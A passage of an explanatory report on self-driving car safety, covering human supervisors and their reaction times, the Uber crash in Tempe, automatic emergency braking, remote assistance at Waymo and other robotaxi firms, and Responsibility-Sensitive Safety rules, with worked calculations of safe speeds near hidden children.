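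Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. None of the 21 braked, about half never tried to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. Most participants had shown surprise more than seven seconds before they reached the object, so they had generally noticed it at first glimpse. Those who crashed had not understood that they needed to act, and almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to do so.

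Trust distinguished drivers who crashed from those who didn't much better than posture did. After the test, 46 people reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, and 21 of them had crashed. None of the other 30 had. Low-trust drivers began to steer a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made almost no difference to the crash rate (9 of 30 crashed with the rule, and 12 of 46 without it).

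The trust result should be treated with some caution because the researchers asked about trust after the event, and having just driven into something may have affected people's answers. The experiment also took place on a test track with no other traffic. Drivers may not have thought a garbage bag was worth swerving for, although they hit the inflatable car about as often. A child is less ambiguous than either, so supervisors would probably hesitate less, but they would also have far less than three seconds to react.

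If Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision is right, an attentive driver would have been braking for only the last 1.16 metres before hitting the girl, which a car at 17 mph covers in 0.15 seconds. A supervisor who waited any longer than that to see whether the car would brake would have had no effect. A supervisor with her foot already over the pedal could have waited about 0.35 seconds, but a good ADS may need that long just to start braking, so even then she could hardly have known that it was failing.

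The supervisor could avoid the delay by braking whenever she sees a child, without waiting for the machine. She would then be at least as useful as an attentive driver if the machine failed. But she would have to stay as ready as a driver for hours without driving, and people lose that readiness.

Drivers can avoid a hazard if they are asked to take over early enough. In a related test-track experiment, an automated system asked drivers to take over shortly before the hazard became visible, and all of them resumed control and avoided it. This is encouraging for Level 3 systems that can predict their limits several seconds ahead, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but a system can't request a takeover for a child it hasn't detected.

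### Supervision on ordinary roads

Cars don't always give drivers even one second's warning to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2025 tests of two real vehicles in situations that their systems could not handle, in which they began to leave their lanes. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would have had about half a second to hear it, understand it and steer.

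People who use supervised systems also describe the lapses that Bainbridge's argument predicts. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of Tesla's driver assistance recalled not paying attention when the system switched itself off. Another, while listening to music or talking on the phone, had forgotten to nudge the steering wheel to show the car that a driver was present. A third found it hard to nudge the wheel firmly enough without switching the system off by accident. Interviews can't show how common such lapses are, but these suggest that a nudge on the wheel is poor evidence that someone is ready to brake, which agrees with the Volvo results.

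### Tempe, second by second

The most thoroughly documented failure of a supervisor is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS was travelling on Mill Avenue, where the speed limit was 45 mph. It hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and she died at the scene.

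Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot over the brake. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. The NTSB matched the ADS's data with video from inside the SUV:

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle, not on the SUV's path | Looking down |
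| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
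| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; braking suppressed for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

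The sensors therefore detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she was steadily crossing the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators had reported seeing people do so.

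Uber suppressed braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. Whenever avoiding a collision required harsh braking, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this second began. If it could still avoid the collision when the second ended, it braked as hard as its settings allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

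The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of that second's effect on the crash. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, and it travelled nearly 19 metres before suppression ended. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²). Full braking from the start of suppression, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up force, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 10 mph. With Uber's own limit on how sharply braking could build up, however, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, so the company had in effect assigned emergency braking to the operator.

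The supervisor could have avoided the collision had she been watching the road. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and the pedestrian was then within an attentive driver's normal field of view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still avoid the collision. Investigators who went to the street at the same hour could see considerably more than the SUV's video shows, which makes the street look very dark.

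About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. So she could take over fairly normally when alerted. In the emergency, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, and until then she had to notice the woman unprompted.

Over the whole trip, the operator looked down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber's test cars had driven the route some 50,000 times, which must have made another trip seem less risky. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. The SUV had an inward-facing camera, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and five months before the crash the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

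Uber later restored the second operator and installed cameras that warn an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and gradually removed the suppression of braking. The new supervision should make an operator more likely to see a pedestrian in time in a case like Tempe, where there were seconds to spare, but it can't give the operator more time to react to a child who was hidden until the last moment.

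### When the supervisor acts too soon

A supervisor can also intervene when the machine is about to do the right thing. In 2018 one of Waymo's test cars was on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left moved abruptly towards its lane. The test driver took control and steered quickly into the lane on the right. He had not seen a motorcyclist who had just moved out from behind to pass on the right, and the Waymo's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

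According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, the automated system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, it slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided both. Waymo published no data that would let outsiders check this, and the result favours its product. The account of the driver's mistake is still believable. He reacted fast to the danger he could see, but he was looking one way, and he took control from a system that could sense in every direction.

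This problem is worse when machine errors are rare. Suppose an ADS mishandles one urgent situation in 1,000, and its supervisor wrongly overrides it in one of every 100 that it would have handled correctly. Even if she catches every real error, she will intervene needlessly about ten times for each time she is needed. Most needless interventions do no harm, particularly if she only brakes. Swerving is more dangerous, and she has little time to choose between the two. Telling supervisors to intervene more readily makes a crash like the one in Tempe less likely, but increases the risk of one like that on El Camino Real.

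### Letting the machine supply the reaction

The roles can also be reversed, with the person driving and the machine standing by. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to detect someone whose path will cross the car's. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not respond. A machine is well suited to standing by because its sensors scan the road in the same way even after thousands of uneventful trips.

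Uber's Volvo came from the factory with such a system. It switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving, because the radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash for the NTSB with its own system active and a driver who did nothing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

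These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to a pedestrian. The system could cut the car's speed by no more than 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave it moving at about 15 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course, a standard XC90 either missed a motorised dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The woman might well have survived if the car had been an ordinary Volvo with an equally distracted driver.

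Evidence from ordinary traffic shows a more modest benefit. In a 2022 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, Jessica Cicchino compared crash rates for cars with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. The system was associated with about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. The gap in the dark is substantial because most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark.

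A child running out from behind an obstruction is a standard but difficult test for automatic emergency braking (AEB). In 2019, the American Automobile Association tested four models with a child dummy that came out from between two parked cars. At 20 mph, the cars hit the dummy in 89% of runs. Newer systems do better, and safety ratings in Europe and the United States now include a similar scenario. Performance can still depend on unexpected details, such as clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2025 that two of three cars it tested in the dark usually hit a dummy wearing clothes with reflective strips, which are supposed to make people easier to see.

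Regulators increasingly require automatic emergency braking (AEB). European Union rules extended pedestrian AEB to all new cars from July 2026. A standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 required it on new cars and light trucks in the United States by September 2029. The American standard covers darkness as well as daylight, and one of its daylight tests uses a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles. An association of carmakers challenged the standard in court, arguing partly that parts of it were not technically practicable.

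AEB handles false alarms partly by waiting until the driver has almost run out of time to brake, so it seldom interrupts a driver who already has the situation under control. Waiting works when someone walks across an open road, as in Tempe, because the sensors can track her for several seconds before the car has to brake. If a child is hidden until she runs out, the system can't track her beforehand. It must detect her, judge her path and brake at once, from whatever speed the driver has chosen.

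A more ambitious version would take over all of the driving for a few moments. In a simulator with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a backup that takes control when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. They did not tell drivers when the backup was active, hoping that they would rely on it less. The person remains the main driver throughout, so she at least doesn't have to watch a machine for hours. But the Gothenburg drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road, so a backup that responds to where the driver is looking would probably not have taken over.

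### The last-moment rescue in fighter aircraft

Military aviation has an unusually successful example of the same division of labour. The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. A computer continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and gives control back. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

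Its engineers had to win over pilots who often fly low on purpose and would have switched off anything that interfered. They ranked avoiding the ground below doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. The system therefore acts only after a competent pilot would have pulled up. The pilot decides where to fly and how low, and the system takes over for a few seconds to perform a single manoeuvre when there is no judgement left to make.

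Emergency braking is similar in that stopping is nearly always the right response to a child in the road. But detection is different. Mountains don't move, so the aircraft's computer can use a map to work out the last safe moment well in advance. Emergency braking can't begin the same calculation until a child behind a Suburban comes into view.

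## Testing a human supervisor at a distance

Robotaxi companies that no longer put a supervisor in the driving seat still employ people in operations centres, who can look through a car's cameras and send it advice. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles what these employees do. Most of the replies describe a job more like staffing a helpline than watching the road ahead.

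### Advice and remote driving

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the role at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who tells a human driver about an unusual road closure. Procedures differ between companies, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane. It slows, stops or carries on, depending on the situation, and sends a question to the operations centre. Cars run by Motional, another developer, also send a proposed plan.
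2. Software passes the question to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The ADS checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. It keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout.
5. The agent returns to the pool, and may next help a car in another city.

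Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. In its reply to Markey, the company said that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent responds. This arrangement avoids the problem of the operator in Tempe, because nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But an agent who receives a request has not seen the street during the previous minute.

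In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. Tesla allows this as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an operator can start driving only when the car is stationary and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but by February 2026 it had used it only in training.

### Why neither can supply the reaction

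If the network takes 0.25 seconds to deliver the picture and a remote driver takes one second to respond, a car at 17 mph travels about 9.5 metres before the driver brakes. On the earlier guesses about Santa Monica, the girl came into view 5.4 to 8.8 metres ahead, so the car would already have hit her.

The command to brake must also travel back to the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and a remote driver would face that delay twice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives Motional's delays as 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 back. Neither company drives its cars remotely at this speed, so the table is hypothetical. It assumes every driver takes one second to respond.

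| Where the driver sits | Network delay, both ways | Distance covered before braking |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | None | 7.6 m |
| Waymo centre in the United States | 0.30 s | 9.9 m |
| Motional centre in Las Vegas | 0.38 s | 10.5 m |
| Waymo centre in the Philippines | 0.50 s | 11.4 m |

Even a quicker driver would brake too late from a distance. Waymo estimates that in Santa Monica, an attentive person in the driver's seat would have braked only 0.15 seconds before impact. If the same person had been driving remotely from Michigan, with 0.30 seconds of network delay, the car would have begun to brake about 0.15 seconds after hitting the girl.

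Remote assistance is even slower, because the ADS must identify a question before an agent can read it. In three seconds, a car at 17 mph covers 23 metres. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't design remote assistance requests to help with collision avoidance.

The same arithmetic explains the low speed limits on remote driving. With Waymo's American delay and a one-second response, a remotely driven car would need about 7 metres to stop from 10 mph, and just over a metre from 2 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own delay is.

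A car in sudden danger has to react without waiting for remote guidance, so the senator's report somewhat overstates the importance of latency when it warns that milliseconds count in that situation. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. If a stationary car needs advice about a road closure, a quarter of a second hardly matters. Whether the scene has changed by the time the advice arrives matters more, and that depends mostly on how long the agent takes to respond.

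### The school bus in Austin

Helping a stopped car interpret a scene is a fairer test of a remote human. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. The street has two lanes each way with no barrier between them, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop.

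NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car then passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

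The ADS had therefore already made the safe choice, and human advice reversed it. The car was then moving past a bus that children were boarding, where a child may run into the road.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, but his report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance probably holds for some kinds of danger and fails for others. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because its own sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But a check that prevents collisions does not tell a car what a flashing light means. In Austin, the ADS sent its question because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

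Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), the Austin school district had reported thousands of such violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers and more than 20 by Waymos. These counts are little help in judging which is worse, because human drivers encounter far more buses, but they do show that a vehicle may fail to stop even when a human makes the decision.

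The evidence does not fully support the trade magazine's headline. The NTSB has established that the agent gave a wrong answer, but its preliminary account does not determine the probable cause or describe what the agent could see. The following explanations are conjecture.

A limited view is one possible explanation. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo's half of the road, but three cars had just driven between the two vehicles and may have blocked the cameras at the wrong moment. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so a still image or choppy video could make them look switched off. Waymo has been testing buses with the school district to learn more about lighting patterns, which suggests it takes this kind of explanation seriously.

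The other traffic may also have misled the agent. When many drivers pass a bus, they give the impression that passing is allowed, and someone who has only just joined the scene may rely on that impression too much.

The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" also combines two questions, which makes the answer ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals. It is unclear from the published account whether the agent could answer "can't tell". A wrong "No" is much more serious than a wrong "Yes" because it sends the car past boarding children rather than keeping an empty car waiting. A better prompt would ask the agent to confirm that the lights are off and the stop arms folded, and the car would stay where it is if she could not.

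Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers, although it also decertifies an agent immediately for a mistake. Markey's report raises two other possibilities, a slow connection and an agent without an American driving licence. Neither seems especially likely. The bus was standing still with its signals on, so an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed what the agent saw. The agent was also in Michigan, not at one of the overseas centres where Waymo accepts local licences.

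One wrong answer can't establish how often agents make mistakes. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March. The NTSB's findings may show whether remote advice regularly contributed to the problem or whether the agent in January merely failed to catch a fault in software that Waymo had recalled the month before.

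### How many people, and how often

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses staff overseas. The more experienced agents who deal with collisions and the police are all in the United States. One of them called 911 after the Santa Monica crash.

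Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and Waymo's typically work nine-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps shifts under eight hours and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A tired agent is less dangerous than a tired driver because the car doesn't depend on her from second to second, but tiredness could still make her more likely to answer "No" carelessly.

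None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure commercially confidential and argued that the raw number of requests would mislead because the ADS resolves most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw number alone, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish how many requests agents answer and how many of those answers change what the car does.

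An outsider can't determine from the staffing figures how often agents handle requests. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds and agents worked without a break, they could handle a request about every three miles. If they were busy only 5% of the time, they would handle one about every 57 miles. Those two rates imply very different levels of dependence on people.

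Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that this share has since fallen to about 6%, which it attributes to better software. But it has not published the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show how far its need for help has fallen.

### San Francisco in the dark

An average workload also doesn't show what happens when many cars have the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would sometimes also request a "confirmation check" from a person before crossing, a precaution dating from the company's early operations.

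Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and managed the early part of the outage fairly well. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 70 agents each answer two questions a minute, for a total of 140. If cars send 100 questions a minute, hardly any of them wait. If a blackout doubles that to 200, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will stand still for more than four minutes, long enough to jam an intersection. The wait keeps growing until demand falls or more agents log in.

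City supervisors held a hearing on the outage on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for at least two minutes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of that length. The figure more plausibly counts stoppages than cars, because one car can stall several times and Waymo's national fleet numbered only about 3,000 two months after the outage.

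A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. The county's transportation authority found that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself (SFCTA, 2026).

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure". That seems right about the queue, although the software's designers also had it request confirmations that it mostly did not need. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is hard if agents deal with each car separately.

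Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. The software change moves some of the judgement from people back to the car. That is probably sensible for dark traffic lights, where the rule is simple and the cars had followed it thousands of times. Moving judgement to the car would be a poor remedy for the Austin problem, where the car needed a better answer.

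### Rules on remote staff

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey published his report at the end of March 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked federal safety officials to investigate. The industry has had a voluntary code of best practice since 2023. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against that code in 2025, and says the programme passed. The audit covered training and working practices, and Waymo's summary doesn't include an error rate.

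California has gone further with new state rules, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes along with the 2024 law behind some of them. Operators must keep a dedicated emergency telephone line, a remote human must be able to immobilise a car, and officials can send electronic messages telling a fleet to avoid an area. Since 1 July 2026, first responders should be able to reach a person on the emergency line within 30 seconds. This limit does not apply to questions from the cars.

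Operators must also report every "immobilization" to the state, including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. These data are useful, but the definition covers only a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for five minutes, receives its answer and drives away appears to fall outside the definition. If so, most of the stoppages in San Francisco would have gone unreported.

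### What a reviewer can check

Response time is the easiest thing to measure, provided it is measured from when the car sends a request to when it acts on the answer. Network latency is only a small part of this time. The average can be a few seconds even when occasional waits last several minutes, so a reviewer should ask for the slowest 1% of response times for each type of request, and for what the car was doing while it waited.

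Measuring agents' error rates requires questions with known answers. An operator can slip recorded scenes into an agent's normal queue without telling her which they are. Waymo already trains its agents on recorded events and samples their work for quality, so this should not be difficult. The scenes should include difficult ones, such as a bus whose stop arms are half hidden while other cars drive past. Reviewers should count wrong answers that release a stopped car separately from those that keep it waiting. They will also need a large sample. If agents make no mistakes in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, an operator would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

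Engineers should also deliberately give the ADS wrong answers, in simulation or on a closed track, to see which it rejects. If it will not drive into a cyclist but will pass a school bus whenever an agent answers "No", the operator needs another safeguard for school buses. A second agent could confirm any answer that releases the car, although this would double the work for those requests.

A tester can cut the connection at inconvenient moments to find out what happens when nobody answers. Aurora says its trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop and, if nobody can resolve the problem remotely, stay there until field staff arrive. A controlled stop may be safe in a side street but dangerous on a railway crossing or outside a fire station, so the test needs to cover the places where cars get stuck.

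The last check is a rehearsal of the San Francisco outage, with every car in a city sending a question at about the same time and perhaps one operations centre out of action. The reviewer needs to know how soon extra staff can log in and how many cars each agent covers at the busiest hour, a ratio that Waymo declined to give at the hearing. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of robotaxis available if necessary. An operator with such a policy should be able to state the queue length at which it starts taking cars off the road, and show that those cars can still find somewhere to park when the traffic lights are out.

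## Checking a driving policy made of written rules

Neither a supervisor nor a remote agent can react in time when a child runs out, so the car's own driving policy has to determine both how it reacts and how fast it passes the school beforehand. Engineers can write the policy as rules, train it on data, or combine the two. Written rules are attractive because a reviewer can read them in advance and work out what speed they allow beside a queue like the one on 24th Street.

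### How rules choose an action

The simplest rule-based policy is a state machine. Engineers define a set of modes, such as following the lane or waiting at a stop line, and the conditions for switching between them. Each mode has its own instructions for speed and steering. The policy is easy to follow, but the car can only respond to situations that engineers have written rules for. A car in lane-following mode with a clear lane ahead won't slow for a queue on the other side of the road unless an engineer has written a condition for queues near schools.

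A cost function is more flexible. The software generates many possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds, gives each one penalties for things such as delay, harsh braking and closeness to other road users, and picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose the car could slow from 17 to 12 mph for 30 metres beside the queue, which would take an extra 1.6 seconds. If the chance of a child running out is one in 100,000, and slowing would prevent the collision, the car slows only if whoever set the penalties, long before the drive, made the penalty for hitting a child more than 160,000 times the penalty for a second's delay.

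Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation needed. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car with ten options for steering and ten for acceleration. It has 100 choices at each step, and so 10 billion possible sequences over five steps. They propose that the software instead choose among manoeuvres that a driving instructor might name, such as overtaking the car on the left.

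The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their paper is best known for adding formal safety rules that limit which commands the policy may issue, so it cannot issue a dangerous one, however well that command scores on comfort or speed.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and they are a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. There are five:

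1. Don't hit the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Any driving instructor could have written this list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added definitions precise enough for a computer to check. For the first rule, they calculate a safe distance from a pessimistic story. The front car brakes suddenly. The rear car happens to be accelerating, continues to do so until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum safe distance d is:

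d = v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)²/2b − v₂²/2B

The symbols mean:

- v₁ and v₂: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- t: the rear car's response time
- A: the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time
- b: the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- B: the greatest braking that the front car might apply

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula gives the ordinary stopping distance.

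For example, if two cars are travelling at 25 mph, with t at 0.5 seconds, A at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16.6 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², that one change more than halves the distance, to 7.3 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make what the paper calls a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than A during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped too close, it must not set off. Similar rules apply to sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways at once. If the other driver fails to respond properly, the car must also swerve or brake harder, provided this doesn't break its duties to anybody else.

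The proof that this works is by induction. A car starts in a safe situation. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response leads to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to check the part of this proof that concerns distances along the road, and confirmed that no collision can occur under the proof's assumptions. A front car that brakes harder than B can still cause a crash.

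The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. For someone standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The pedestrian can then travel 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. This assumes that the pedestrian notices the car and stops, which a nine-year-old running across a road may not do.

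The paper gives a distance of about 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but its own formula gives about 5 with the same settings. If this is an error, it is on the cautious side. An outsider can find the discrepancy with a calculator because the rule is written down.

### The rule on limited visibility

A driver who says she couldn't see the child is often told she should have been more careful. RSS turns this into a requirement to allow for a road user in every hidden place, moving at any speed that isn't "unreasonable". The limits on reasonable speed can vary with the place, the road layout and who has priority.

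The result then depends on those limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a child hidden behind a parked car, but conclude that a passing car can assume the pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in" (here, step into its path). On that reading, a car could pass the Suburban at 25 mph and still comply with RSS. It would have to brake once the girl appeared, but if it braked properly and still hit her, it would not be responsible under RSS.

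Mobileye's later summary, *responsibility sensitive safety*, sounds more cautious. Its example of limited visibility is a crowded school drop-off zone, where children act unpredictably, and it says automated cars are expected to take similar care to human drivers. The same definitions can fit both positions, depending on the sideways speed assumed for a hidden child. If that speed is zero, the car need not slow down at all, but if it is a child's running speed, the car may have to crawl. A reviewer told that a car complies with RSS should therefore ask what speed was assumed. The 2017 paper argues that regulators should set such values because they determine what every driver may assume about others.

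### From a hidden child to a speed

The simplest rule for an occlusion is that the car must be able to stop before the point where a child could appear. If that point is 5 metres ahead and the ADS responds in 0.3 seconds, the car can travel at up to about 15 mph with hard braking of 8 m/s², or about 12 mph with braking of 4 m/s².

But the distance to the gap shrinks as the car approaches, and no moving car can stop in zero metres. What makes the problem soluble is that the child also needs time to reach the car's path. Let c be the sideways clearance between the Suburban and that path, and u the child's speed. She needs c/u seconds, during which a car at speed v travels vc/u. If she appears when the car is closer than this, its front will have passed before she gets there. The car therefore has to be able to stop within vc/u, and setting this equal to the stopping distance gives the highest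 permissible speed:

v = 2a(c/u − t)

Here a is the car's braking and t its response time, as before. Someone still has to choose u. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as that a pedestrian may walk at up to some maximum speed or change direction at up to some maximum rate. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

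The draft gives the maximum speeds as symbols, without values. One of its scenarios covers road users at an intersection who are hidden by an object such as a bus, and another covers pedestrians in or near a crosswalk. Neither scenario exactly matches a child crossing between queuing cars, although the working group intended the scenarios as building blocks for more complicated ones.

A companion literature review collects measured speeds, and the table applies the formula to some of them. It assumes a clearance of 1.5 metres and a response time of 0.3 seconds, and rounds the results to the nearest mile an hour.

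| Assumed speed of child | What the figure measures | Time to cover 1.5 m | Limit, braking at 8 m/s² | Limit, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 1.00 s | 25 mph | 13 mph |
| 1.8 m/s | Fastest walk in a laboratory | 0.83 s | 19 mph | 10 mph |
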